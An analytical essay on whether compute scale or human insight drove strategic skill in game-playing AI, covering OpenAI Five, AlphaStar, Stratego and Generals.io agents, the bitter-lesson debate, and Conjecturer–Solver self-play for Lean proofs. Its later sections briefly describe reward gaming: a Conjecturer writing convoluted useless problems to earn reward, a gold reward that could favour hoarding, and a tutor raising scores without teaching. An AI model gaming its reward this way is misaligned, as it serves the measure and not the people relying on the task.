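The apparent trend depends on which estimates are used. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis that argued growth had stalled, because the language model GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch AI's current figures, the ratio is nearly 500.

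This problem affects the 2019 systems less, because they didn't search during self-play. In Epoch AI's database, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are the two largest training runs published up to the end of 2019. Language models soon overtook them.

| Model | Published | Training FLOP | Compared with AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 times |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
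| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 190 times |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 4,500 times |

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the largest training runs since then have probably used more compute than it did. Epoch AI forecast that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

Training compute for game-playing models did not grow in this way. Rahman and colleagues found no game-playing models above 10^23 FLOP after 2017, although by the estimates here AlphaStar and DeepNash probably both exceeded that threshold. Training Ataraxos took less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

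### Human and machine practice

A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would have played for 36,500 hours, or a little over four years without a break. OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years, about 11,000 times as much. Each AlphaStar agent played for roughly 1,100 years, about 260 times as much.

OpenAI Five's total playing time depends on how it is counted. Berner and colleagues describe batches of about two million steps every two seconds. At 0.133 seconds of game time per step, that is 365 years of play a day, or 66,000 years over 180 days. OpenAI's own total is lower, at 45,000 years, probably because it used smaller batches for part of the run. Both totals count a team's play once. Counting each of the five heroes separately, as one would for a human team, raises OpenAI's total to 225,000 years.

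Other choices make the gap smaller. Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute, which would be around 9,000 years of play if playing time scaled in proportion to compute.

People also learn outside the game. A new Dota player already knows what a map is, expects a wounded enemy to retreat, and can read a guide or ask a friend. Professionals study recordings and discuss tactics between games, which doesn't count as playing time. OpenAI Five had to discover nearly everything by trial and error.

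AlphaStar got some of this inherited knowledge from 971,000 recorded human games. At 11 minutes each, they contain only about 20 years of play, compared with the 1,100 years each agent played afterwards. But the human players had already learned through practice which strategies were worth using, and the 1,100 years don't include that practice.

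## Scale or insight: what the cases support

The claim that scale, rather than insight, produces strategic skill combines three claims that need different evidence:

1. Mastering these games required a very large amount of compute.
2. A large amount of compute was enough, given learning methods that researchers already had.
3. Scale beats insight in general, in games and elsewhere.

The word "insight" is ambiguous too. It can mean knowledge of a game, such as which items a Dota hero should buy, or knowledge of how to train a program, such as training only on the moves that matter most. People who argue about scale often confuse the two. Go and Stratego programs trained with much less compute have shown that the large runs in those games used far more than necessary, and none of the systems became strong through compute alone. But the most influential argument for scale is about the first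 kind of insight, knowledge of the problem, and the cases contradict that argument much less than they contradict the slogan that compute alone is enough.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made that argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), published a month before OpenAI Five beat OG. Sutton argues that researchers usually work as if the compute available to them were fixed, so they improve a program by adding what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but compute keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Programs built on human knowledge then level off, and simpler methods that can use the extra compute overtake them.

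Sutton draws this pattern from four fields. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. Statistical methods beat speech recognition programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes in images. Sutton thinks search and learning, which includes self-play, are the two methods that can use almost any amount of compute.

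The essay recommends building in only "meta-methods", which can discover knowledge for themselves. Somebody has to invent those methods, so this isn't an argument against insight into learning. Sutton's later remarks in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) fit that reading. He described AlphaGo as a scaled-up TD-Gammon with an innovation added to its search. He also agreed with Patel's suggestion that the essay doesn't claim careful tuning by researchers fails, only that it scales much worse than compute. Sutton called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70 years.

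Berner and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI Five, calling the scaling up of existing methods the key ingredient. Their batches were 50 to 150 times as large as AlphaGo's, their network was 20 times as large, and they trained for 25 times as long. They expect scale to matter even more on harder tasks, at least with current methods.

The writer Gwern Branwen (2020) goes further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, distinguishing a strong and a weak version of the idea. In the strong version, once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied tasks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge. In the weak version, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent each part of an intelligent system before they can scale it. OpenAI's use of PPO with a simple network was a bet on the strong version. AlphaStar, with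 its league, its human games and three methods of learning from wins, looks more like the weak one.

### Where the human knowledge went

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved their knowledge elsewhere. He points out that image recognition networks depend on convolution, which people designed so that a network can recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Learning this from data would take vastly more compute. People also choose the network's structure, prepare the training data and plan the training. Brooks therefore wants to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

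Gary Marcus, a psychologist, had made a related argument about Go. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes a system's abilities as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except e. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, but its programmers gave it tree search, convolution, the rules and the board. They also had it use the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had much less built in. It received the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus suspects that the Atari method would have failed at Go, but cites no experiment.

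Some of this built-in structure proved unnecessary. AlphaZero kept the tree search but did not use rotations and reflections, even in Go, and it still matched AlphaGo Zero with far less compute.

The same accounting works for the other games. The table lists the main things people supplied besides compute.

| System | Knowledge of the game | Methods added to standard learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Hand-chosen rewards, item scripts | Surgery on the trained network |
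| AlphaStar | Human games, summaries of human strategies | League with exploiters, UPGO |
| Honor of Kings agent | Shaped rewards, line-ups balanced with human records | Curriculum with teachers and a student |
| KataGo | Inputs and small rules specific to Go | Mix of quick and full searches |
| Ataraxos | Many hand-designed inputs | Weakening damping, training on a quarter of the moves |
| Generals.io agent | Hand-designed record of past events | Averaged network, training on a quarter of the moves |

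Brooks is right that human ingenuity never disappeared, but the kind of knowledge people supplied changed. OpenAI Five's designers decided how much reward a kill earned, and AlphaStar's designers decided which human strategies to reward. In the later Stratego and Generals.io agents, most of the game knowledge is in the inputs, which highlight information that might be useful, and the network learns what to do.

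In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka describes the project as another case in which the bitter lesson held. Yet Straka saved compute by giving the network a few hand-picked facts about the past. A learned memory would have been more general, but it would have made each training round much slower.

A commenter on Brooks's post suggests a useful way to judge built-in knowledge, by whether it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The shaped rewards that Straka and colleagues tested in Generals.io pass this test because they leave the best strategy unchanged. OpenAI's reward for gold fails because it could make hoarding gold more attractive than winning.

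### Was so much compute necessary?

A successful training run shows that its compute was enough, but not whether less would have worked. In Go and Stratego, later programs succeeded with much less. KataGo matched ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the chip time, and Ataraxos became stronger than DeepNash at about a five-hundredth of the cost.

The minimum compute needed to learn the full game of Dota 2 or StarCraft II is still unknown. It could be close to the 2019 figures or far below them. Rerun needed a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute, but that was still a large run, and nobody has published an agent of that strength trained with less. The smaller StarCraft II systems each learned only one race on one map. Generals.io doesn't help settle the question, because no large project had ever tackled it.

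It is easier to defend the claim that the methods of the time required large compute. Tencent's small copy of AlphaStar's league failed at first, but the same machines produced a strong agent after the team changed the training. Any claim about how much compute a game needs therefore applies only to a particular method.

### Were compute and known methods enough?

OpenAI Five is the best example in favor of scale. Its learning algorithm was already public, though the team had expected to need something new. Branwen quotes Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that they "never seemed to hit a wall". However, when the team tried to add more heroes, the agent improved too slowly. More compute might have solved the problem, but in Honor of Kings, Tencent's agent reached its target with 40 heroes only when it trained with a curriculum.

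Critics can also point out that both 2019 projects relied heavily on human help. OpenAI used scripts and shaped rewards, and Berner and colleagues say the shaped rewards were important for successful training. AlphaStar used human games at every stage. The best reply is that this help only saved time and a longer run could have done without it.

Generals.io is the best evidence for that reply. The 2025 agent needed human games to get started and shaped rewards to stop it from attacking constantly. The 2026 agent played far more turns and needed neither. Straka describes the earlier techniques as patches for a shortage of experience, which had "nothing left to patch" once the simulator was fast enough. This is close to what Sutton's essay predicts, but besides playing more, the 2026 agent had a different network and began training with the generals close together.

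The agent evidently didn't need shaped rewards, but the evidence that they would have harmed it is inconsistent. Straka reports a test in which shaped rewards slowed learning early on and later made it unstable. In the tests Straka and colleagues published, however, agents with shaped rewards learned faster and were still ahead on average after 48 hours.

No comparable evidence exists for StarCraft II. In DeepMind's small experiments, an agent trained without human games hardly learned to play, and nobody has published a full-scale training run from scratch.

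Large runs also make it hard to tell which human choices mattered. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they settled many details of OpenAI Five, some of them large, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, because full experiments cost too much. "Known methods plus scale" is a fair description of the learning algorithm, but nobody knows how well the program would have done if a less experienced team had made the other choices.

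Results from small tests do not always hold in longer runs. In two long Generals.io runs, Straka compared values of λ, the setting that controls how much an action's credit depends on later events. The run with λ = 0.7 led for the first 70 hours, and then the run with λ = 0.9 overtook it and slowly extended its lead. A team that could test for only three days would have chosen the wrong value for a week-long run.

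### Does scale beat insight in general?

The gains from more compute and better learning methods multiply. If a new method learns as much from one game as the old one did from thirty, it has the same effect as thirty times as much compute, as long as the advantage holds at larger scale. That is often unknown. For example, nobody appears to have run Ataraxos's method with as much compute as DeepNash used.

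In Stratego, better learning methods reduced the cost about ten times as much as better chips did, in only three years. This conflicts with the view that progress comes only from cheaper compute, but much less with Sutton's view, because most of the known improvements were general. Damping and selective training work in other games too. In Wu's tests of KataGo, general changes also saved more compute than knowledge of Go did.

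AlphaStar is harder to reconcile with Sutton's view, because the human games it learned from were a form of built-in knowledge and kept helping throughout reinforcement learning. Patel argued in the interview that imitation helps in general because a system whose first attempts are reasonable gets some answers right, and trial and error can then build on them. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but in practice always has been, because people become committed to it and more scalable methods overtake them. Go and Generals.io both fit this description, since the programs that learned from scratch became the strongest. In StarCraft II, no program trained without human games has overtaken AlphaStar in the seven years since, though possibly nobody has seriously tried.

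KataGo also remained vulnerable to adversaries trained to beat it, even after its developers had nearly doubled its training compute, so whether scale produces skill depends on how one measures skill.

### What the cheap programs inherited

Defenders of scale have a good answer to the successors that needed less compute, which is that earlier projects had already done the most demanding work. Branwen writes that it is easier to make something efficient after it exists than before. Branwen also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener wrote that scientists who know a problem has a solution are already halfway to finding it.

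In Stratego and Generals.io, later agents clearly built on earlier work. DeepNash showed that self-play without search could produce a strong Stratego player. The 2025 Generals.io agent used a network design from DeepNash, and the 2026 agent used a transformer adapted from Ataraxos. According to Straka, the team even copied the exact value, 0.267, that Ataraxos used to limit the size of its updates. The Nvidia chips that trained the later agents were products of a market for much larger training runs, mostly for language models rather than games.

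But most of the learning methods came from outside the large game projects. PPO's developers tested it on small networks. The theory behind Ataraxos's damping came from work on small games, as did the evidence that plain policy gradient methods can handle hidden information. Much of what made the later programs cheap to train came from inexpensive research like this. The large projects showed what was possible and contributed some useful designs.

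### From games to forecasts of advanced AI

Branwen includes OpenAI Five and AlphaStar in a long list of systems that became more stable or more capable as researchers used larger networks, more data or more varied tasks. Branwen concludes from this pattern that general intelligence may need little more than simple learning algorithms, varied experience and enough compute.

The two game systems support only part of that conclusion. They show that an existing algorithm can keep improving over far longer runs than before. They don't show that skill at one game transfers to other tasks, because neither system played a second game. David Churchill, who reviewed the AlphaStar paper, said in Smithsonian magazine's 2019 article *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that even within StarCraft II, AlphaStar had to train on every new map, while people adapt to one quickly.

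More varied training might fix that problem. Branwen cites experiments with simple video games in which agents trained on hundreds of levels did badly on new ones, while agents trained on thousands began to cope. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, which trained on random maps, also coped with unfamiliar ones, but a new map is a small change. Ataraxos's developers used one basic method for four games but had to train a separate program for each.

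Branwen's 2020 forecast relied mainly on the language model GPT-3, which had just learned to do many tasks without specific training. Branwen imagined a much larger model, trained on text, images and video, as the core of an agent that learns thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning. According to a note added to the essay in October 2025, this was roughly right. Such a system broadly resembles AlphaStar more than OpenAI Five, because it learns first from human data and then by trial and error.

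Sutton expects human data to matter less in future. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) counts StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the successes of an "era of simulation". Silver, who was one of AlphaStar's leaders, and Sutton write that the era's agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models did better there because human text covers so many subjects, but Silver and Sutton argue that AI lost much of its ability to discover things for itself in the process.

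Silver and Sutton's main example of how to get it back is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. They present this as the beginning of a shift toward experience. It also shows how useful a relatively small amount of human data can be at the start, which is the point Patel pressed.

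### Self-play without an opponent

A program can learn mathematics by setting itself problems, even though mathematics has no opponent. In a common arrangement, one copy of a language model (the Conjecturer) writes problems and another (the Solver) tries to solve them. As the Solver improves, the Conjecturer has to find harder problems, so in principle the two can keep improving together, as the two sides do in a game.

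In practice, earlier versions stopped improving even with more compute. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identified one reason. Most methods reward the Conjecturer only for problems of the right difficulty, and over a long run it learns to write strange problems that are difficult but useless for training the Solver. The rules of a two-player game prevent this, because a strange move that is hard for the opponent to answer is a good move if it wins.

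Bailey and colleagues made two changes. The Conjecturer now starts from a specific problem that the Solver has not yet solved and writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new problem between 0 and 1 for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × g,

where s is the share of attempts in which the Solver succeeds and g is the Guide's score. Problems that the Solver never solves earn nothing, and neither do the easiest 30 percent.

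Suppose the Solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at a clear problem and one of eight at a convoluted one. Without the Guide, the reward is 0.75 for the clear problem and 0.875 for the convoluted one. If the Guide scores the clear problem 0.8 and the convoluted one 0.1, the rewards become 0.6 and about 0.09.

The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. From the fitted curves, they predict that self-play would eventually solve 7 percent more problems than their best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Self-play solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that the ordinary method never solved.

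After about 200 rounds, the small model had also solved more problems than a version with 671 billion parameters, but the comparison is uneven. The small model made eight attempts at each problem in every round, or about 1,600 in all, and trained on the results, while the large one had four attempts. The small model was also tested on the problems it trained on, so the result doesn't show how much better it became at new ones.

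Self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning when the researchers removed the Guide and stopped giving the Conjecturer unsolved problems to start from. Removing only the Guide lowered the predicted final solve rate from 67.1 to 65.5 percent, a small difference given that the estimate moved by about 1.1 percent when they left out some of the data. The Guide had a much clearer effect on the problems themselves. Without it, more than 80 percent of the Conjecturer's problems eventually required the Solver to prove that at least one of several statements was true, compared with fewer than 10 percent in the original set.

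The Solver could also disrupt training. With one common training method, its answers varied so little that it solved a given problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer then received almost no reward and stopped learning. The damping in Ataraxos and the entropy bonus in the Generals.io agent help prevent a similar loss of variety.

These results fit the pattern in the games. Extra compute helped little until the researchers changed the method, and then the new method could use a lot of it. Bailey and colleagues also relied on human judgment, writing the Guide's instructions after reading generated problems and noting their flaws. The Guide doesn't learn, and they doubt that a fixed Guide will be enough for the hardest problems. They tested only one size of model.

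Like the rules of a game, the Lean checker determined reliably and with little computation whether an attempt had succeeded. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for other two-team contests, provided a computer could simulate them hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Most work outside games and formal mathematics has neither a fast simulator nor a clear test of success.

Real-world tasks have no winner to determine the reward, so Silver and Sutton propose using measurements from the world instead. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a language tutor from exam results. These measurements are shaped rewards on a larger scale, and they carry the same risk as OpenAI's reward for gold, because a tutor can raise exam scores without teaching much of the language. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust the reward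 as the agent learns, but they only sketch this idea and don't test it. The agent would still have to learn at the speed of real students and patients, so it couldn't get 45,000 years of practice as it could in a game.
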